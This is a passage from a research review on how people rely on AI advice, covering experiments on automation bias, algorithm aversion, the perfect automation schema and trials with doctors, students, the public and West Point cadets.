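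Participants also agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones (79.7% against 70.7%), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This gives a d′ of about −0.29, where zero means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong (5.10 against 4.82 out of 7).

This result probably reflects the questions more than people's general ability to judge AI. The questions came from an earlier experiment, described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 32 questions based on children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Most people's own guesses on questions like these are wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tend to sound right. Participants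 also didn't answer on their own first, so the 79.7% may overstate over-reliance.

Some of the official answers are also debatable. According to the answer key, our eyes have more than a million moving parts, which seems true only if individual light-sensitive cells count as moving parts. A participant who knew some anatomy might have rejected that answer with good reason.

Noticing contradictions did help in the 308-person experiment by Kim and colleagues. Contradictions appeared only in explanations of wrong answers, because ChatGPT's explanations of right answers had contained none. According to one paragraph, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half. Participants answered 16.7% of the questions correctly when wrong answers came with a consistent explanation,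 and 30.3% when the explanation contradicted itself.

How useful it is to spot contradictions therefore depends on how often they accompany errors in a given system. Even when contradictions reliably indicate errors, they may be rare. In the materials Kim and colleagues used, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so someone who rejected only those three would still have accepted nine wrong answers. ChatGPT wrote these explanations after the researchers asked it to justify a wrong answer, so the proportion may differ in ordinary use, but a mistake can clearly be fluent and consistent.

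Information from outside the answer can expose that kind of mistake. When Kim and colleagues added links to sources, agreement with wrong answers that came with an explanation fell from 82.8% to 76.9%, while agreement with right ones stayed about the same (78.2% and 79.9%). Participants opened the links only about a quarter of the time. The links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones a little better, whereas a preference for consistent answers would help only if consistent answers were more likely to be right.

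### Beliefs after using Theta

The second study also tested whether the videos' effects on belief lasted once people had seen an AI at work. About half the participants rated the models' mental capacities before answering the questions, and the rest rated them afterwards.

Average cognitive ratings fell from 5.83 before using Theta to 5.41 after among people who had watched the companion video, and from 5.33 to 4.79 among those who had watched the tool video. Ratings of emotional capacities didn't change detectably, which makes sense because questions about tears and jellyfish provide little evidence about whether an AI has feelings.

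Dennett had predicted a similar pattern with chess computers, in which people begin with a high opinion of a machine's rationality and lower it as flaws appear. In this study, eight questions undid much of what a video had just added. But the analysis was exploratory, the evidence is fairly weak (p-values of 0.04 and 0.015), and the change was not significant when all groups were combined.

Participants could learn about Theta's flaws mainly from its contradictions, and half of its paragraphs contained one. An overseer whose AI always sounds coherent would see fewer reasons to lower their opinion of it, even if it were wrong just as often, so a flattering description could influence them for much longer.

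People's starting beliefs had changed a little too. Average ratings of ten selected capacities were lower in August 2025 than in November 2024, mainly because cognitive ratings fell from 5.58 to 5.22. Chen and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with the technology. But they recruited the first study's sample by self-reported knowledge of AI and the second's by how often people used language models, which may account for some of the decline.

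### A video about a perfectly rational machine

None of the videos presents AI as hyper-rational. The machine video doesn't mention feelings, but it depicts a language model as closer to a skilled guesser than a perfect reasoner. The companion video raises people's opinion of the model's thinking, but also of its capacity for emotion. None of the three makes claims about accuracy, the part of the hyper-rational depiction most likely to affect reliance.

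The setting was also very different from a real oversight job. Participants watched one video and used Theta straight afterwards, nothing important depended on their answers, and most knew little about AI or the subject of the questions. Agreeing less often with an assistant that is wrong half the time does no harm on average, but the same suspicion of one that is right 95% of the time would mostly lead people to reject good answers.

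A fourth video could use the same narrator and graphics to present a language model as a flawless reasoner. The test would be more informative if the AI were usually right and contradicted itself only as often as real systems do. The questions should also cover subjects that participants know something about, because otherwise they can judge an answer only by how it sounds.

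## How people who trust AI respond when it is wrong

Some people already believe that AI hardly ever makes mistakes. When it does make one, they may miss it because they see little reason to check, which leads to over-reliance. Or they may notice the mistake, lose faith in the AI, and stop using it even where it is better than they are, which leads to under-reliance. There is some evidence for both reactions.

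### Wrong answers to logic puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people, that tested how often people accept an AI's wrong answers. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

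Participants with access to ChatGPT could choose whether to consult it on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had access and 121 worked alone. Those with access opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

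People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to an AI solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers overall (77% against 65%), even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

Across the three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the acceptances "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

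The 73.2% figure overstates how much harm the AI did. In the first experiment, the AI was set to give wrong answers on some puzzles. People opened the chat on 53% of these puzzles and accepted the wrong answer in 80% of those cases, or on about 42% of the puzzles overall. But they solved only 14 percentage points fewer of these puzzles than people who worked alone. So in roughly two-thirds of the cases where people accepted a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without the AI too, in many cases with the same tempting answer.

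People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers rather than correct them, with odds 4.4 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. The odds were about half as high for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was also associated with lower odds, slightly more strongly than need for cognition.

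In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave's combined figures imply that time pressure raised the share of wrong AI answers people accepted only slightly, from about 76% to 80%. But the share they corrected fell from about 18% to 6%. A hurried overseer may therefore suspect an output is wrong but not have time to work out why.

### Attitudes to AI and judgments of faces

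*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested people on judging faces, which most people have some ability to do. The 295 participants saw 80 faces, half of them real and half computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction of "real" or "synthetic" that was right half the time. The researchers told some participants that the predictions came from an AI and others that they came from humans.

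Participants agreed with 76% of the right predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. In an earlier study, people without any guidance classified faces correctly 67% of the time. Someone equally accurate who ignored the predictions would agree with 67% of the right ones and 33% of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore seems to have raised agreement with both right and wrong predictions by about ten percentage points, leaving overall accuracy at 66%. That makes the damage from wrong advice fairly similar to the 14 points in the puzzle experiment, although people accepted wrong answers much more often there.

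Pearson and colleagues measured performance with d′, which they describe as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. But they calculated it by comparing how often people answered correctly when the guidance was right with how often they answered incorrectly when it was wrong, so it measures how well people told right guidance from wrong. Agreement rates of 76% with right guidance and 43% with wrong guidance give a d′ of 0.87, close to the published average of 0.90.

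Participants who disagreed more with negative statements about AI, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", discriminated less well, as measured by d′. Agreement with positive statements made no detectable difference. Among people who thought the guidance came from an AI, d′ was about 0.19 lower for each additional point of disagreement on the five-point scale, which corresponds to three or four percentage points of accuracy. Some unease about AI, of the kind that stories about HAL might encourage, was therefore associated with slightly better judgment.

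The link was not statistically significant among people who thought the guidance came from humans. Pearson and colleagues conclude from this contrast that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to bias people. This conclusion is too strong, because chance can easily make the same link significant in one group and not in another. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in accuracy, in discrimination or in how often they followed the guidance.

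The two experiments differ in how people received advice. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender"* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw argued that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. Both arrangements exist at work, where a doctor may see software's assessment of every scan and a lawyer may turn to a chatbot only when stuck.

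### Trust measured before the next decision

Both teams measured attitudes to AI after the task, so the answers may partly reflect what had just happened, as in the Dublin game. Neither team assigned beliefs at random or investigated where they came from. The people who trusted AI most may have learned to do so from films, advertising or years of useful answers, and these experiments can't show which.

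In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors make 30 diagnoses from lists of symptoms, first alone and then with a simulated AI's suggestion. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. This timing let the researchers relate each rating to the doctor's next decision.

When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses that differed from their own first answer, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Too much and too little trust were therefore associated with opposite errors, even among professionals who had just seen how the AI was performing. The ratings don't prove that trust caused the errors, since a doctor who found a run of cases difficult might have both trusted the AI more and diagnosed less well.

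Srinivasan and Thomason also cite earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. A story about a perfect computer would presumably affect this kind of general attitude rather than a doctor's opinion of a diagnostic program after using it on 20 cases. If general attitudes matter, they probably matter most before a person has much experience with the system.

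### The perfect automation schema

The prediction that people will reject a machine after seeing it make a mistake predates modern chatbots. In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema", a mental picture of automation as infallible. Because people expect mistakes from a colleague but not from a machine, a machine's error should surprise them more and reduce their trust more.

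*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) studied university students who used an automated aid to search slides of military terrain for a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. It therefore seems to have made students more willing to accept the aid's answers, but not necessarily better at spotting the wrong ones.

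According to Shaw and Nave's summary, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm aversion* (2015) that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it err. The paper's subtitle describes this avoidance as erroneous, which is true only if the algorithm is better than the alternative.

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues (2015) then divided the schema into two beliefs and measured them separately: a high expectation of how well automation will perform, and an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were weakly correlated, and only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted a loss of trust after errors. All-or-none thinking was also among the most robust predictors of lower trust in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, which asked people about a robot's threat assessments.

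Depicting AI as hyper-rational could encourage people to believe either that it is rarely wrong or that it is never wrong. Advertising a system as 99% accurate raises expectations but allows for occasional errors. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL claims a perfect record, and the astronauts plan to disconnect it after a single apparent fault.

### Comparisons with human advisers

If people hold machines to a standard of perfection, they should lose more trust in a machine than in a human who makes the same mistake. This part of the theory has not held up well. By 2023, some experiments had supported it, but more recent ones had contradicted it. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment designed to find out why. Participants did a simulated X-ray task with an adviser presented as an AI, an expert or a novice.

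Rieger, Manzey and other researchers now describe an "imperfect automation schema", in which people trust an AI less than a human from the start (*Imperfect Automation Schema*). Trust in both falls in the same way after a failure and recovers slowly as correct recommendations accumulate. People therefore trust the AI less after an error because they trusted it less to begin with, not because they penalize machines more for failing.

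*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) also found no extra penalty for automated support that seemed biased. Participants considered decisions on hiring and bonuses, and some saw a shortlist made up mainly of men, a possible sign of bias. They trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but the suspicious shortlist had a similar effect whichever type of support had produced it. Bias is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer, so this is only indirect evidence about factual errors.

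Researchers still use the idea that people expect machines to be perfect and so lose trust in them quickly after an error. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* uses it to explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automated aids. The evidence supports this idea for some people, who expect machines to be either perfect or useless. It gives less reason to think that people in general are harsher on machines than on each other.

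### Why one belief can have both effects

The two predictions are compatible if people react to the errors they see rather than to all the errors an AI makes. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter and why an all-or-none belief is easier to overturn than a high expectation.

Suppose two overseers expect a new AI to be right 95% of the time. The first expects occasional errors and is about as confident as if they had already seen the AI get 19 of 20 outputs right. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is perfect and a 10% chance that it is right only half the time, which also averages to 95% (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%).

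Now the AI makes one mistake:

| Expected accuracy | First overseer (high expectation) | Second overseer (all-or-none belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 95% | 95% |
| If the overseer notices it | 90% | 50% |
| If the overseer takes it for a right answer | 95% | 97% |

If the first overseer notices the mistake, the record becomes 19 right out of 21, or about 90%. The second overseer believes the AI is either perfect or no better than a coin toss, so noticing a single error leaves only the coin toss. If nobody notices the mistake, the second overseer counts it as another success and becomes surer that the AI is perfect. The same belief therefore leads to over-reliance when errors stay hidden and to under-reliance when they are obvious.

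Real people don't calculate like this, but some of the evidence fits. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants tried to pick out a terrorist from a set of people. Nobody who decided without advice chose the person labelled C. When the researchers said that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C. Those participants explained that they trusted AI and believed it didn't make mistakes. One wrote, "I think that advanced artificial intelligence cannot be wrong." They gave these reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying the choice. Nothing in the task could have shown them that the AI was wrong, whereas Dzindolet's students began with similar faith in their aid and lost that faith because they saw the aid fail.

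### Four mistakes with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people need to see errors before they adjust. In the third experiment, 420 students answered two-choice reasoning questions. About half then discussed five of the questions with an AI, while the rest received one-line hints.

For the first four questions, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure about (95% confident on average). Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many of the students who talked to the AI abandoned their right answer on the fifth question.

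| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, most students resisted an AI that had always been wrong. But feedback also made a good record persuasive. Two-thirds of the students gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of because an AI with a perfect record disagreed. Feedback can therefore also cause over-reliance if the AI's first few outputs happen to be right.

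The first experiment, with 123 students, included an AI that was right on two of the first four questions. All the students received feedback, and this time the last question was one they felt unsure about. The AI changed the minds of 95% of students if it had been right four times, 80% if it had been right twice and 61% if it had never been right. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students had little confidence in their first answers. Seeing the AI make errors reduced its influence, but students did not dismiss it even after four.

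Trust also started high. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, the AI changed the minds of 88–90% of students on the last question, whatever its record. Students had some sense that an AI with a poor record was less reliable. On a seven-point scale, they rated how often it was wrong at 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the AI that had been right four times. But they followed its advice just as often, so people's opinion of an AI again did not match their use of it.

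People who know a subject can notice an AI's errors without any feedback. Students always began with a question they felt confident about, and on that question the AI changed 84% of minds when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they felt unsure about, the AI was not detectably more persuasive when it argued for the truth. An overseer who knows the field may therefore catch errors that a novice can discover only from the outcome.

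In a fourth experiment, the AI was more persuasive than human advisers (83% against 65%) and gained more from a good record. The human advisers were other participants who made their own arguments, so the AI may have been more persuasive because it argued better rather than because students preferred machines. The results therefore may not contradict the imperfect automation schema, in which people trust humans more.

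### When visible errors lead to under-reliance

People who see an AI make errors can reject more of its wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned money for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They accepted 58% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 80% among the other participants, and they accepted slightly more of the right answers, 92% compared with 88%.

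These rates correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.3 to 1.2, so participants became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also solved more of the puzzles without AI available (64% versus 42%), which suggests they were working harder. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The acceptance rates also exclude puzzles on which people left the chat closed, so they could leave out participants who gave up on the AI.

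Like Theta, the AI in this experiment was wrong about half the time, so distrusting it was often reasonable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid. To find harmful under-reliance, researchers need a system good enough to be worth using. Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI was right 71% of the time, close to the 70–75% threshold, and some doctors rejected many of its correct diagnoses.

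Overseers are therefore probably most likely to rely too much on an AI when its errors look plausible, they know too little to recognise those errors, and nobody reports the outcome. They are probably most likely to rely on it too little when they expected no errors and it makes rare but obvious ones.

In a single job, some of an AI's errors can come to light while others stay hidden. If a loan officer follows an AI's recommendation to lend and the borrower defaults, the error eventually becomes obvious, but nobody finds out if the officer follows a recommendation to refuse someone who would have repaid. An officer who began by thinking the AI infallible could come to distrust its approvals, even if most are sound, while still accepting its refusals without question.

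## Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

Few people in the experiments on puzzles, faces and trivia were trained in the task, but many real overseers are, and some have also learned about AI. Even trained military crews have followed machines that were wrong and ignored machines that were right. A preprint of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

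The two papers report the same experiment on identifying aircraft, first with the general public and then with future army officers.

### Friend or enemy

The first version, run in 2022 and published by Horowitz and Kahn in 2024, involved 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had to look at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

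A supposed teammate then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Each participant played ten rounds, five easier and five harder. In about one in nine rounds, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

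The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how they had described the teammate, so a "well tested" AI was wrong about as often as an untested one. Most people were also bad at the task. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer, they got an average of 2.65 right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as well tested raised that rate by less than two percentage points, and the increase came mainly from people who already trusted AI more than the median participant did.

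### The familiarity curve

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge of a subject to overestimate their grasp of it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who knew a little to rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted.

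The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 19% among the people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% with more familiarity, and fell to 22% among the most familiar. These estimates come from a statistical model that holds people's other characteristics at their averages. The curves for knowledge of AI (measured by two quiz questions) and experience with it (such as programming or using AI applications) were flatter, and both peaked at 25%.

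Familiarity is the most relevant of these measures to the influence of stories. The question asked what exposure people had had to the topic of AI, and the possible answers included:

- never having heard of it
- having heard about it in the news or from friends or family
- following AI news closely
- having some formal education or work experience in AI
- having extensive experience in AI research or development

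The lower part of this scale is therefore a rough measure of how much people have heard about AI from others, while the upper part measures education and work. The rise from 19% to 29% fits the idea that hearing about AI makes people more willing to follow its advice, and it fits the American panel survey in which people who followed technology news became more supportive of AI. But nobody assigned people to hear about AI, and those who seek out news about it may already have been more open to its advice. The question also didn't mention films or ask what the stories had said, so someone who had read about flawless machines could give the same answer as someone who had read about chatbots making things up.

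The evidence for the fall is weaker. Few people scored at the top of any of these scales; for example, only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The model also fits a smooth arch to the data, so it could show a decline where reliance actually levels off.

The curve for the combined index of familiarity, knowledge and experience starts at 20%, peaks at 25% and ends at 16%, but most of its drop below the starting point is outside the range of observed scores. According to the published coefficients, the 16% applies to an index score of 1, while the highest score anyone had was 0.86. At that score the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI.

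### Why switching doesn't measure calibration

Even a well-established curve would show only how often people changed their answers, not whether the changes were for the better. Suppose someone gets half of their first answers right and receives advice that is right half the time. Over 100 rounds, the advice will agree with the first answer in about 50, contradict a wrong answer in about 25, and contradict a right answer in about 25.

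With 20 switches, this person finishes with 70 correct answers if every switch is from wrong to right, and 30 if every switch is from right to wrong. If they can't tell good advice from bad and switch equally often in each direction, they finish with 50, the same as if they had ignored the advice. The switching rate is 20% in all three cases.

The third case is probably close to what happened to most of the public, whose practice scores were barely better than chance. For someone who is guessing, following a teammate who is right half the time is no worse than sticking with the first guess. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak of the curve as automation bias and its low starting point as algorithm aversion, but switching rates alone aren't enough to establish either.

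One result in the preprint comes closer to measuring calibration. Among people who got fewer than three practice rounds right, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. So people who knew more about AI may have been better at choosing when to follow it, at least if they were poor at the task. This result is also based on few people, because the highest levels of background were rare.

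### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. They invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

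The researchers looked for errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture. They counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to follow its correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
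| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of being misled when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Average accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |

The AI misled cadets less than half as often as it misled civilians. The first two percentages look low because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. The estimates of 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets cover only rounds with wrong advice, so they give a better idea of the risk. The cadets' figure is fairly imprecise, with an interval from 4.4% to 12.1%, because cadets made only 20 of these errors.

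Cadets were also more skeptical than the public that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by about 27 percentage points, while among cadets, disagreement exceeded agreement by about 7 points. This was the survey question closest to the part of the hyper-rational depiction that concerns error.

The cadets trusted AI in general about as much as the public did, scoring 0.61 against 0.59 on an index from 0 to 1. They were more likely than the public to think it exciting, useful and dangerous, but much less likely to call it sinister. In the experiment on real and synthetic faces, people with fewer negative views of AI, including the view that it is sinister, were slightly worse at judging its guidance. The cadets show that people can doubt a machine's accuracy without suspecting it of bad intentions.

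### The missing agreement

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice, and that whatever protects people from automation bias may not reduce algorithm aversion. The published counts don't support this, because they seem to include people who had no reason to switch their answers.

The 718 of the public's rounds counted as rejections of correct advice must include many in which someone's first answer was right, the AI gave the same answer, and the person kept it. The AI was right in about half of the public's 1,592 rounds, or roughly 796, so 718 rejections would be a rate of 90%. But there were only two possible answers, so someone could reject correct advice only if their own first answer was wrong. With an accuracy of around 52%, people would have been wrong at first in only about half of the 796 rounds. The cadets' figure must also include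 rounds in which they agreed with the AI, since they were right more often to begin with.

A rough correction gives a much lower rejection rate for cadets. If their first answers were right as often in these rounds as in practice (77%), the AI contradicted a wrong answer in about 59 of the roughly 258 rounds in which it was right. Cadets followed it in about 29 of those 59 (258 minus the 229 counted as rejections), so they rejected about half of the advice that could have helped them. The same calculation for the public gives a rejection rate of about 80%.

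These estimates could easily be far off, because practice had no time limit and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change them a lot. They do show that the two groups could have treated good advice very differently despite near-identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, but this finding depends on the same counts.

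### Responding to a label

The cadets also paid more attention to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told it was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested, but whether it was an AI or a human made little difference (6.5% and 6.1%). The young civilians didn't respond detectably to either description. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

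Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of calibration, since an adviser's test record is a better reason to trust it than whether it is a machine. Relying on test records would be sensible in most workplaces, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so cadets gained nothing by favouring it. They doubted that AI is generally more accurate than people, yet one favourable sentence about a particular system nearly doubled how often they changed their answers. An overseer with the same habits might resist stories about AI in general but be easily swayed by a supplier's claims about testing.

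### Whether training explains the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education made the cadets better calibrated, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the effect of training as the study's finding, although the experiment had no untrained cadets and tested nobody before and after a course. In the same article, Horowitz says more cautiously that the results suggest training could be effective, and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military.

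The cadets differed from the public sample in other ways. They all attended a selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and people in different countries may treat AI advice differently. The cadets were also more likely to be men (72% versus 43%) and to have studied science or engineering (59% versus 36%).

Above all, they were better at identifying aircraft. Someone who has clearly seen the shape of a wing has more reason to ignore a teammate who disagrees than someone who is guessing. In the full sample of 9,000, people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. The difference in skill may partly reflect effort, since young people with some university education should be able to learn three features of an aircraft if they try.

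Kahn and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a regression on 870 easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. With practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and beliefs about AI held constant, the cadets' odds of being misled were still about 60% lower than the public's. None of these other characteristics, including practice scores, predicted errors.

This is some evidence that skill isn't the whole explanation, but it is weaker than it looks, because five practice rounds measure skill crudely and adjusting for them removes only part of its influence. Skill may also have two opposite effects. Skilled participants are presumably surer of their right answers, but they also have more right answers that the AI could lead them to change. If these effects roughly cancelled out, practice scores would seem not to matter even if skill explained much of the difference between the groups.

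The regression also fits poorly with the training explanation. If cadets resisted bad advice because they had learned about AI or had become more sceptical of it, people with more background in AI, or less favourable beliefs about it, should have made fewer errors. Neither measure predicted errors, so the regression does not support the idea that the cadets' lower opinion of AI's accuracy protected them. However, it is too imprecise to rule out modest effects of knowledge or belief, and training could have worked in another way, such as by teaching cadets to make decisions under pressure.

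Kahn and colleagues also argue that the cadets' greater knowledge of AI puts them further along the familiarity curve, closer to good calibration. This depends on which version of the curve you use. In the unadjusted data, switching peaked at an index score of about 0.22 and then fell. The statistical model's curve peaks at about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, so by that curve they should have been among the people most willing to switch.

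Finally, the surveys took place three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the aircraft task doesn't depend on technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' stronger background to the spread of AI tools since 2022. In the study of videos about language models, participants' ratings of the models' mental abilities fell noticeably in nine months. Civilians in 2025 might have trusted an AI teammate more or less than civilians in 2022 did.

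A new civilian group would remove the gap in time, and randomly assigning some cadets to take an AI course later than others would test the effect of the training. The task may also need to show the AI's recommendation before asking for an answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including doctors, deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. The aircraft task always asked for an initial answer before showing the AI's, so it may underestimate how often the same cadets would follow a system that shows its conclusion first.

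### Doctors and soldiers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that gives a less encouraging view of training. It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

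These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (interval about 8 to 20 points). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it clearly didn't make the trained doctors safe from bad advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into even obvious errors.

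Another study found the opposite tendency among soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was largest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

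The researchers call this algorithm aversion and report no sign of automation bias. The preference for human sources is clear, but whether it was a mistake depends on whether the AI's information was as good as the officers'. Someone who prefers human advice can still accept too many of an AI's wrong recommendations. But the result does contradict the simple prediction that soldiers will defer to a machine because they think it is more objective.

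Senior officers also seem to distinguish between systems. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it was more precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. The survey measured the officers' attitudes, not what they would do with a recommendation.

In an Australian experiment, AI advice had no detectable effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*) showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees had to decide whether to fire a simulated gun. In some films, labels imitating AI software identified what was on the screen, correctly or incorrectly. Neither kind of label significantly changed how often trainees made the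 right decision, although with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The trainees could also see for themselves whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera, and Dobos and colleagues think they trusted their own eyes more than the software. The West Point cadets may have resisted the AI for a similar reason, since they could more often recognise the aircraft without its help.

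## Comparing Japan, China, India and the United States

People in different countries grow up with different stories about machines, so comparing countries seems like a natural way to test whether stories affect trust in AI. Measurements of trust mostly don't fit the usual argument that Japanese people trust machines more than people in the West do. That argument credits Japanese trust to Astro Boy, a kind and brave robot, and blames American fear on the *Terminator*. In the largest recent survey, people in Japan were among the least willing to trust AI.

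### Robots with heart and machines without it

Some researchers also cite religion as an explanation. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* notes the common claim that a history of animism, the belief that objects can have spirits, leads East Asians to see robots as more human-like and to view them more positively.

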